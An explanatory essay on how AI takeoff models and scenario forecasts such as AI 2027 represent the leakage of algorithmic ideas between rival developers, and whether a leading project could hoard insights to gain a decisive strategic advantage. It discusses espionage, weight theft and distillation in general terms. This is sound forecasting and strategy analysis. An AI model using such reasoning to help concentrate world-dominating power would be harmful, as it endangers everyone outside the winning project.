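# How AI takeoff models and scenario forecasts represent the spread of algorithmic ideas

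## What leaks between AI developers, and how a forecast can represent it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the research that improves them. Some forecasters build models of it, sets of equations that link computing power and research effort to what AI systems can do. Others write scenarios, which are dated stories of how events might run. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In this scenario, AI takes about a year to go from outperforming the best human programmers to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically all mental work.

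In a takeoff forecast, the leader is the most advanced AI developer or country, and followers are the rivals behind it. Anyone who writes such a forecast has to decide what happens to the followers, who read the leader's papers, hire its researchers and sometimes spy on it. Any such flow of research ideas is called leakage. If ideas leak quickly, several developers may go through takeoff almost together, but slow leakage might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. That term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". By this definition, a company could ruin all its competitors and still be far from having a decisive strategic advantage.

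### Insights and weights

An algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts these insights by the stage at which they apply. Some, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, improve a model before or during its main training. Others apply after that training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. The rest make a finished model cheaper or better to run. The report's definition includes practical know-how as well as concepts, but excludes chips, raw data and anything already public.

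Insights range in size from a tuning trick that may need only a few sentences to a custom training pipeline that can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Larger insights are not necessarily more valuable. Experts at RAND's workshop pointed out that the transformer's attention mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. An earlier RAND report on securing them describes weights as the product of all the data, algorithms and computing power that went into training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating that work. Someone who obtains an algorithmic insight still has to build a model with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the insight's value lies in the successive generations of models its new owner can build, provided they have the chips, data and engineers. This ability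 to put outside ideas to use is called absorptive capacity. Russia lacks it in AI 2027, where Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies but get little from them because Russia has no serious AI project of its own.

Weights and insights also differ in size. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, compares a stolen frontier model of about 2 terabytes with about 1 kilobyte of important secrets a month. Dean calls this a difference of around a million times, though the two figures imply about two billion. Either way, a thief needs a fast connection out of a guarded datacentre to steal the weights, but can memorise the secrets. Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading American company had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them unaided. Stealing weights also leaks some insights, since someone who studies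 the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

### How ideas reach a rival

Publication is the most open channel, and it includes announcements as well as papers and code. Forethought argues that OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to reproduce because it included a graph of performance against the computing power spent on answering. Researchers who change employer take what they remember with them. Others accidentally reveal information in conversation or conference talks. The experts RAND consulted ranked human sources above every other threat. Espionage ranges from state hacking to petty bribery, such as the $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner that Dean imagines.

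In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. The rival's model gains some of the same abilities, but the rival doesn't get the weights and doesn't necessarily learn how the leader produced those abilities. In a post that sketches two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic treats distillation and access to chips as the main factors in whether Chinese companies catch up.

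A follower may also discover the same idea independently, which ends the leader's advantage without any leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights stay exclusive for weeks and others perhaps for years. Independent discovery makes leakage hard to isolate in the record, because an outsider who sees two companies release similar systems a few months apart usually cannot tell whether the second copied the first or found the idea on its own.

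### Effective compute and the progress multiplier

Forecasters put ideas and hardware on one scale by using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An idea that halves the computing power needed for a given ability doubles effective compute, as would adding a second datacentre of the same size. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early source for the concept, estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Raw computing power accounted for a factor of 300,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 25. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplied yearly gains of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from larger investment and 3 from algorithms, and rounded the product down to tenfold growth a year.

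The threefold figure for algorithms has reasonable support. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to a gain of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running models and also found a gain of about 3 times a year, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. But *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some estimates could change by close to a factor of ten if researchers relaxed their statistical assumptions.

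Epoch AI also raises the possibility that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. A carefully built dataset is too big to pass on in conversation, so the larger the share of progress that comes from data, the less of it will leak through talk and staff moves.

Effective compute also doesn't capture how the same idea can help some developers more than others. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical case of an innovation that saves a factor of two on a tiny model and a factor of ten on an enormous one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which innovations that help equally at every scale made up only around a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of computing power. A leaked idea may therefore help a smaller developer less than it helped the developer it leaked from.

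The other quantity takeoff forecasts need is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. In AI 2027's example, a company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it stays far below the speed of the AI workers themselves. In the scenario, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each running at 30 times human speed, makes algorithmic progress only four times faster.

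### Time, private ideas and the capability gap

People who say that one developer is ahead of another may mean any of three measures. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The stock of private ideas is the number of useful insights the leader has and the follower lacks. As a practical version of this count, Dean suggests ranking the past month's sensitive information by usefulness and asking how much of the top 10 kilobytes a rival has obtained. The capability gap is the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's at one moment, usually measured in effective compute.

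The same time lag can mean very different capability gaps, depending on how fast research is moving. If two developers have the same chips, software efficiency triples every year, and the follower is six months behind, the capability gap is about 1.7 times (3^0.5). If AI help makes research ten times faster, six months contain five years of ordinary progress, and the same six-month lag means a gap of 243 times (3^5).

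If twenty equally useful insights make up an ordinary year's tripling, each adds about 5.6 percent. A six-month lead meant ten private ideas at the old pace and means a hundred at the new one. The time lead has stayed the same, while the number of private ideas has grown tenfold and the capability gap has grown by a factor of 140. Conversely, a follower that managed to keep the gap at 1.7 throughout the fast period would trail by only 18 days.

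A constant six-month lag is a rather generous assumption about the follower, although it can look neutral. When the leader becomes ten times faster, the follower continues at the old pace for six months, and the gap grows from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 243. To stay six months behind after that, the follower must also become ten times faster, so it must build, buy or steal AI researchers about as good as the leader's were six months earlier. At its old pace, it would need five years to make the progress the leader made in those six months.

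Forethought plots a version of this for national economies. Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same ratio of output. If their growth accelerates along the hyperbolic curve Forethought uses, the smaller country in effect follows the larger one's path a constant number of years behind, but the ratio of their outputs keeps widening.

All these figures are illustrative, and the large one is extremely sensitive to its inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates into a yearly gain of about 2.5 times, which would change 1.7 to 1.6 and 243 to roughly 100. A yearly gain of six times, the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), would change them to 2.4 and nearly 7,800.

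It is also unclear whether a tenfold pace could last for six months. A 243-fold gain amounts to almost eight halvings of the cost of training a given model. AI 2027, in a worked example with a multiplier of 100, guesses that only five to ten halvings might remain before progress levels off. If the leader reached that ceiling, a follower six months behind would reach it six months later, and the gap in algorithms would close completely. That leaves open whether the leader could do something irreversible in the meantime.

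### Six ways to put followers into a forecast

AI 2027 and its supplements treat followers in four different ways. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* predicts only when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, so it does not need to model followers. The main scenario places OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, has Chinese companies pool their insights from mid-2026, and has China steal one model's weights in February 2027.

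In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, frontier developers open nearly all their research to the public, and the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group released the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. A forecast can also use a gap-closing rule, under which a follower gains faster the further behind it is. The rule comes from economists who study how poorer countries catch up. Forethought applies that reasoning to AI, but without an equation.

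| Representation | What the modeller must assume | A forecast that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| No follower at all | Rivals neither contribute to the leader's progress nor change its decisions | AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* |
| Fixed lag | The follower repeats the leader's path, including every acceleration, a constant time later | AI 2027, for DeepCent before the theft |
| Shared pool of ideas | Which developers can draw on the pool, and how well each can use what is in it | AI 2027, for Chinese companies from mid-2026 |
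| Gap-closing rule | How strongly the follower's gains rise with its distance from the leader, and what its absorptive capacity is | Forethought, in words only |
| One-off theft of weights | Which model the thief takes and when, whether the thief has the chips to run it, and how soon it goes out of date | AI 2027, in February 2027 |
| Full publication | What share of progress consists of ideas that developers can publish, and who has the means to use them | AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* |

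Each representation acts on a different measure of the lead. A fixed lag holds the time lead constant, while the capability gap varies with the pace of research. A gap-closing rule acts directly on the capability gap, and the time lead is an output of the model. A shared pool gives all its members the same algorithmic ideas, but a member with few chips can still be far behind in effective compute.

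Stealing model weights raises the follower's level once. It can also increase the follower's speed, because the stolen model can do research. AI 2027 estimates that China could have increased its research pace by nearly 50 percent with the weights of Agent-1, an earlier OpenBrain model.

Even with full publication, the *AI 2040 transparency plan* would keep weights, some datasets and some training settings private inside guarded datacentres. It gives a rough guess that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak.

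## Takeoff models with a single developer and no followers

The main quantitative models of takeoff leave followers out. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) simulates how quickly AI would go from being able to automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. *GATE* builds on Davidson's approach to automation in a model of the whole economy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement on a fixed stock of chips. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and updated in 2026, forecasts when AI will automate coding at the leading company and how soon superintelligence will follow.

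Each of these models has a single level of software efficiency (the algorithmic part of effective compute), so there is no gap between developers to measure.

### The idea-production equation

All four models use some version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. In GATE, the version for software is:

(dS/dt) / S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

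- **S** is software efficiency. GATE typically starts it at 1, so an S of 10 means that one unit of computing power does what ten did at the start.
- **(dS/dt) / S** is the proportional growth rate of S.
- **R** is research input. In GATE this is money spent on software research. Other models use researchers, human or AI, and sometimes the chips they need for experiments.
- **θ** (theta) is the baseline productivity of research.
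- **φ** (phi) is the effect of past progress on further progress. If φ is positive, ideas get harder to find as software improves. If it is negative, earlier discoveries make new ones easier.
- **λ** (lambda) is the effect of adding more research at one time. If λ is below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because two teams make the same discovery.

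The ratio λ/φ determines whether AI research can keep accelerating. Forethought calls this ratio r and defines it as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. Each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last if r is 3, and 35 percent longer than the last if r is 0.7.

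Forethought illustrates this with AI systems that write research papers. At first, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite in the model after eight months. Real software must have limits, so GATE multiplies the growth rate by a factor that falls to zero as S approaches a maximum.

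Every paper in this example immediately improves every AI, and nobody outside the group writes papers. The larger models make similar but harder-to-spot assumptions about how ideas spread.

### Whose software the models describe

In *GATE*, S has a single value for the whole world. One imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to give a typical household the best possible consumption over time. Any improvement in software applies at once to all the world's computing power. Leakage in GATE is therefore perfect and instant, although the paper doesn't use that term.

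GATE does have an optional setting for spillovers, called the R&D wedge, because a company captures only part of the benefit of the research it pays for. With a wedge of 2, the planner acts as if each dollar spent on research had the effect of fifty cents, and so invests less. The wedge changes how much research takes place, but every new idea still reaches everyone. Epoch AI lists the omission of market structure and strategic behaviour among GATE's limitations. One of its examples is that GATE cannot represent how market concentration affects a company's decision to hold back a new capability.

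Davidson's model also uses one level of software, and it tracks the effective compute of the largest training run in the world. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of them. Takeoff lasted about three years in the median simulation, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.8 and 12.5 years. These forecasts are now mostly outdated. His median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, but computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updated versions of the model give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

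The model has only one level of software, so whoever carries out the largest training run has the world's best algorithms. Some of the growth in effective compute comes from devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to a single run. If that share went above half, no rival could carry out an equally large run at the same time. Davidson's summary lists the framework's notable limitations, such as leaving out data as an input and neglecting deployment delays, but the absence of rivals isn't among them.

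The AI Futures Model describes one company and has no term for ideas that arrive from other companies. The company's research effort is the number of experiments it can run multiplied by its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The number of experiments depends on the company's own coding labour and chips. AI gradually takes over the coding and then the research taste. In 38 percent of the December 2025 simulations that used co-author Eli Lifland's estimates, better research taste alone was enough to make progress accelerate after full automation.

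The 2026 updates still model a single developer with no followers. They add an explicit simulation of the leading company's training runs, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from its latest software improvements. This change made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower. The updates also add two new ways to estimate when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the leading developer's revenue. Revenue must depend partly on competitors' products and prices, but the model calculates it from AI capabilities alone.

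Forethought is less clear about whose software it means. It imagines a pool of automated researchers equivalent to millions of top human ones, and compares this pool with the few hundred thousand people who do AI software research worldwide. The pool could belong to one company or several. Near the end, Forethought says that an actor who develops superhuman AI quickly might pull far ahead with little warning, but it doesn't calculate how far.

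### The calibration problem

To estimate r, analysts compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort over the same period. Nobody has good records of the effort behind each company's algorithms, so analysts usually count the researchers in an entire field. Forethought relies heavily on an Epoch AI study of image recognition that used this method. The study's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for four other areas ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

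Forethought raises these numbers to a range of about 1 to 4, mainly because they don't include new capabilities or improvements made after training. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would lack. It does not adjust for where a developer's ideas come from.

This omission matters if the model is supposed to describe a single company. The historical estimates come from fields in which researchers could read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. Applying these estimates to one company makes sense if the company finds all its own ideas, or if every other developer speeds up by the same amount and keeps sharing. No real AI company finds all its own ideas. Other developers could turn out to speed up by roughly the same amount and keep sharing, but then the company wouldn't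 pull away from them.

The AI Futures Model has a related problem. It takes the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024 as an input and attributes all of that growth to the leading company's own research effort. If the company learned anything from rivals that year, the model overestimates how productive the company's staff were.

A model overstates how much AI speeds up a developer's progress if it credits the developer's own staff with ideas that came from outside. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses 100 new ideas a year, all equally valuable, and finds 20 of them itself and gets 80 from outside. AI then makes the developer's own research ten times faster, while everyone else continues at the old pace. The developer now finds 200 ideas a year and still gets 80 from outside, for a total of 280, or 2.8 times as many as before. A model that credited all 100 original ideas to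 the developer's own staff would predict a tenfold increase.

The result depends heavily on what happens outside the company:

| Situation | Ideas found by the developer | Ideas from outside | Inflow compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this developer speeds up tenfold | 200 | 80 | 2.8 times |
| It speeds up tenfold and rivals stop sharing | 200 | 0 | 2 times |
| Everyone speeds up tenfold and keeps sharing | 200 | 800 | 10 times |
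| Only the outsiders speed up tenfold, and they keep sharing | 20 | 800 | 8.2 times |

The last row assumes that the developer can absorb 800 outside ideas a year with its old workforce, which is doubtful. Still, it shows that a developer that depends mostly on outside ideas gains more from faster research elsewhere than from an equal speed-up of its own research.

Outside ideas matter less as the developer's own research gets faster. A hundredfold speed-up raises the inflow 20.8 times, about a fifth of what the single-developer model predicts. Spillovers therefore don't rule out an intelligence explosion. If r is above 1 for the developer's own research, progress will still accelerate eventually, but from a much lower starting speed.

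That delay could matter for rivals. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes one month, the whole sequence of doublings would take about 2.7 months without any limit on software. At a fifth of the speed, it would take more than 13 months, which gives followers much more time to copy, steal or independently discover what the leader knows.

### Duplicated discoveries

The figure of 2.8 assumes that all 280 ideas are different. But a developer whose research is ten times faster will probably discover some ideas it would otherwise have learned from others. If it finds half of the 80 outside ideas itself, it ends up with 240 different ideas, 2.4 times as many as before. If it finds all 80, it ends up with only 2 times as many, and the outside world contributes nothing new.

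Duplication inside the company also matters if the developer speeds up by adding AI researchers. Ten times as many researchers will make fewer than ten times as many different discoveries if they often work on the same problems. By default, useful coding labour in the AI Futures Model rises with roughly the square root of the number of coders working in parallel. If the same were true of discoveries, ten times the researchers would find about 3.2 times as many ideas, and the developer's total inflow of ideas would rise by a factor of only 1.4. Forethought's chart of progress in the first year after full automation leaves out this effect.

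Past duplication has the opposite effect. If several secretive companies each spent months on the same discovery, the field used more researchers than it needed. A single well-coordinated company could then make the same discoveries with fewer people, so an estimate of r based on the whole field might be too low for that company. The second row of the table may also be too pessimistic, because a developer cut off from its rivals would eventually find some of the missing ideas itself. These four models include no data on which of these effects is largest.

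### When a second developer matters

The best reason to leave rivals out of a takeoff model is that a modeller may not need them to forecast when a capability will first arrive. The past performance of the best AI systems already reflects what their developers learned from one another. If the mix of internal and outside ideas stays about the same, the modeller can extend that performance trend without knowing the proportions.

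A simplified version of the AI Futures Model uses three estimates that Kokotajlo made in 2026. He estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that AI would be able to replace all human coders once the speed-up reached 20 times. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. A second developer would affect the forecast date only by changing one of the three estimates.

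The assumption of a stable mix is also more plausible before full automation than after it. As long as the leading companies sell their best coding tools, outside researchers get faster too, which is closer to the third row of the table than to the first. That would change if a company kept its best systems for its own research.

Leaving out followers is also practical, because adding even one means deciding how far behind it starts, how many chips it has and how quickly ideas reach it. Epoch AI chose a single planner for *GATE* partly to avoid arbitrary decisions about the structure of the AI market. That seems a sensible trade-off for a model of global economic growth.

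But a developer can only have a decisive lead over other developers. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full study behind his summary, Davidson argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world. Other things being equal, he therefore expects fewer important AI developers and a higher chance that one gains a decisive strategic advantage. The argument is plausible, but his model can't test it because nothing in the model spreads from one developer to another.

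Suppose a follower stays six months behind the leader during Davidson's 10,000-fold growth in effective compute. At a steady pace of growth, the capability gap is 4.6-fold if takeoff lasts three years and 100-fold if it lasts one, as his argument would suggest. But AI might also help the follower copy the leader more quickly. If the lag shrank in proportion to the length of takeoff, from six months to two, the gap in the one-year takeoff would still be 4.6-fold. A model of only the leader would give the same result with either lag, because the leader's path does not change.

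The same is true of the developer whose inflow rises 2.8 times. A rival might draw on the same 100 ideas a year, including the leader's 20. If all the leader's discoveries continue to leak, the rival's inflow also rises 2.8 times and no gap opens. If the leader stops all leakage, the rival gets only 80 ideas a year, and the leader gains ideas 3.5 times as fast as the rival.

When the AI Futures Model came out, Kokotajlo said he didn't expect any company to get as far ahead as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. He had to rely on his own judgement because the model includes only one company.

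## The case that a leader can hoard its ideas and pull away

### Lags between rivals and the length of takeoff

The argument that one developer could pull far ahead of all the others is older than the takeoff models that omit rivals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compares how long a takeoff lasts with the time between rivals' starts. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of intermediate length could have either outcome.

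Bostrom estimates typical lags from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop, including the fission bomb and the first satellites. The lags ranged from about one month for human spaceflight to about 60 months for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects, even though the country that was behind often benefited from espionage and public information.

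Six military and space projects are weak evidence about software, as Bostrom partly acknowledges. His example closest to an algorithmic insight is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. British government cryptographers had known two of its central ideas since the early 1970s and kept them secret, but they lost their exclusivity when academic researchers discovered the ideas independently in 1976 and 1978.

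Bostrom expects imitation to slow the leader down, but he doesn't assume, as a gap-closing rule does, that this effect grows as the gap widens. It may even weaken, because a follower that falls too far behind may not understand the leader's latest advances, or may lack the technology they apply to. The leader may also get better at preventing leaks, or sabotage its competitors.

Bostrom also argues that a leader can win even if takeoffs overlap. In his example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, and the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The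 example uses a fixed lag, so it assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader that would let it move faster than the leader did.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom later argued that a single company is more likely to gain such a lead by making a critical algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computing power. Breakthroughs are rare and unpredictable, and they happen in one place, whereas computing power is already spread across many owners and anyone with enough money can buy more. If developers published everything, they would differ mostly in computing power and data.

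### Kokotajlo's argument for a slower takeoff

Many people who reject Bostrom's picture expect AI progress to be continuous and spread among many projects. The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this forecast for the sake of argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

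Kokotajlo starts with how big a lead a country would have needed in the past. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. One of his examples is that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Another is Germany in 1939, which he thinks could have beaten the whole world of 1910. A commenter objected that Germany would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied its tanks. Kokotajlo disagreed, but said he was no historian.

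He reasoned that if a 30-year lead was enough at the old pace, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and a 0.3-year lead when it is a hundred times faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War.

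Kokotajlo then pointed out that technology projects often have leads of 0.3 to 3 years. A leading AI company would only have to keep such a lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries (using them without sharing them). He thought investors or a parent company could pay for this. In 2019, DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing roughly a billion dollars a year.

A leader could also hoard its ideas while selling access to its AI systems. Another commenter noted that Google makes money from its search algorithms without giving them away, and an AI company could do the same. Rivals could still copy some of the systems' abilities through distillation. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole AI industry to fund a secret project, whose budget would then grow with the industry.

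Bostrom notes that hoarding has a drawback, because researchers like to work where they can publish, especially the most capable young ones, who gain the most from showing what they can do. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her notes on Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace doubts that companies will face a real choice between selling and hoarding, because she expects one to be obviously better in the circumstances. Her example is the inventor of writing, who probably shouldn't have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power alone.

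### The hoarding model

Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer the objection that, to pull away, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas and decides whether to hoard or release each one. A project can use every public idea plus its own private ones. Other projects may independently discover the ideas it hoards. In the later version, a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use.

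Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 50 private ones, and each of ten rivals has 40. The leader can use 1,050 ideas and each rival only 1,040, so the leader progresses faster than any single rival, even though the rivals together have discovered 400 private ideas, assuming no duplicates.

This works only if the rivals keep their ideas from one another. If they pooled them, each could use 1,400 ideas and the leader would fall behind. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be hard to form, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also argued that a successful coalition would count as another project that might gain a decisive strategic advantage. In AI 2027, which he co-wrote six years later, the Chinese companies do pool their insights.

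The post ends by sketching how this might happen. The leading companies "go quiet" early in the acceleration but continue to benefit from public research. One of them is a year ahead, and leaks and spying cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That range seems to be an arithmetic slip, since 10 to 100 times half a year is 5 to 50 years. At the lower speed, the lead would be equivalent to 5 years, far short of the 30 his argument requires.

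### Why a lead in ideas is not a lead in time

A few months after publishing the post, Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake. He had treated a lead measured in private ideas as if it were a lead measured in time. If everyone's research is speeding up, a leader's stock of private ideas can grow while its lead in time shrinks.

Suppose the leader has 100 private ideas. If the field finds 100 ideas a year that a follower can use, the follower needs a year to have as many as the leader has now. If the field finds 1,000 a year, the follower needs about five weeks. At that rate, the leader would need 1,000 private ideas to be a year ahead.

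Kokotajlo explains this with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same thing happens in the model if every project hoards all its ideas.

Real projects get many of their ideas from others. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader finds 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from public discoveries. In the car analogy, this is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90 percent of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo concludes that for such a leader, keeping a three-year lead throughout takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

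The mistake undermines the 2019 argument's central comparison. A 30-year lead at 100 ideas a year and a three-year lead at 1,000 ideas a year both amount to 3,000 ideas, so the time needed for dominance has fallen by a factor of ten but the number of private ideas needed hasn't changed. The leads of 0.3 to 3 years that are common today amount to only 30 to 300 ideas at the old pace.

Bostrom's fast takeoff largely avoids this problem because the acceleration happens inside one project, while its rivals continue at the old pace until they reach the same stage. A leader with a six-month head start is still six months ahead when it takes off. In Christiano's version, the whole world speeds up together, so a lead that a company built up beforehand shrinks to a much shorter time.

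### Leaks at human pace

Part of the case still holds if leaks don't speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a 10- to 100-fold acceleration would bring only a small increase in successful spying and leaking, because the work would still involve people in human institutions. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He wasn't very confident, and said that new AI tools could make spying either easier or harder.

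Suppose an insight takes six months to leak. A leader whose research becomes ten times faster then has ten times as many private insights at any time. If the whole field also becomes ten times faster, this larger stock gives the leader the same lead in time as the smaller stock did before, while the lead needed for dominance falls to a tenth of what it was. The 2019 argument depends on roughly this result. The calculation assumes that nobody else discovers the same insights within the six months, which becomes less plausible as other developers speed up.

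Kokotajlo made a stronger version of the argument in a later discussion of Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world. If a country's progress is 100 times faster than normal, he argued, foreign engineers still need about as long as before to reverse-engineer a new product. By the time they succeed, the product is probably obsolete. He also expects leaks to become rarer once AI does the research, because no people will know the important secrets and a human spy won't be able to get a job in a company staffed entirely by AI.

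Bostrom similarly argued in 2014 that an AI system whose parts all share its goals has no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe. This could matter a great deal, since the experts RAND consulted ranked human sources as the greatest threat to algorithmic secrets. The argument depends on the AI systems being loyal to the project, or at least to one another.

The disagreement is mainly about whether the follower also has AI to do its copying. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay, replied that copying should speed up about as much as invention, because the copier's AI does the same kind of work and starts with clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be almost true if both sides had similar AI, but he was thinking of a period of months or longer in which only one side had superintelligence, or was at least much further into takeoff.

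Davidson used AI 2027 as a rough guide. In that scenario, when the leader's algorithmic progress is 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that six months would then be about a millionfold gap in effective compute, and accepted that copying might well be too slow for the follower to catch up. He added that followers would get roughly equal AI once the leader's software progress levelled off. Human-pace leaks therefore help a leader that is already far ahead much more than they help it create the lead, because at that earlier stage its rivals have AI almost as good as its own.

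### How much of the research one company would need to do

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He stood by his claims about how long a lead needs to be and how common such leads are today, but no longer thought he had shown that a company could keep one through takeoff. In reply to a comment, he said slow leaks would definitely help the leader, but that it was unclear whether they would offset the automatic shrinking of its lead. He still thought, with some hesitation, that a decisive strategic advantage was more likely this time than in the past.

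He also suggested that the leader might do much more than a tenth of the research. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gave no calculation, but a simplified version of his model gives a sense of what that figure requires.

Suppose the leader starts with 100 private ideas and hoards everything it finds, while everyone else publishes. The field, including the leader, used to find 100 ideas a year and now finds either 1,000 or 10,000. The leader needs a 3-year lead at the lower rate and a 0.3-year lead at the higher one.

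| Leader's share of new ideas | Time to build the required lead at 10 times the old pace | Time at 100 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 26 years | 2.6 years |
| 30 percent | 6.7 years | 8 months |
| 50 percent | 2.8 years | 3.4 months |

A leader with a 30 percent share would have to keep its secrets for nearly seven years at ten times the old pace, longer than Kokotajlo thought a company could manage. At a hundred times the old pace, eight months would be enough. Kokotajlo's figure is therefore plausible only towards the upper end of Christiano's range.

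In Kokotajlo's model, a project with more usable ideas discovers new ones faster. This effect would help the leader, but the table leaves it out. The model also favors the leader by assuming that ideas never leak, that nobody rediscovers them, and that there are always more to find.

That last assumption is doubtful for algorithms. AI 2027 guesses that five to ten halvings of training cost might remain once research is 100 times faster. At the ordinary rate, with efficiency tripling each year, that is only three to six years of progress. A lead equivalent to 30 years would have to come mostly from weapons, factories and other technology that the leader's AI helped to invent, and the company would still need to build them.

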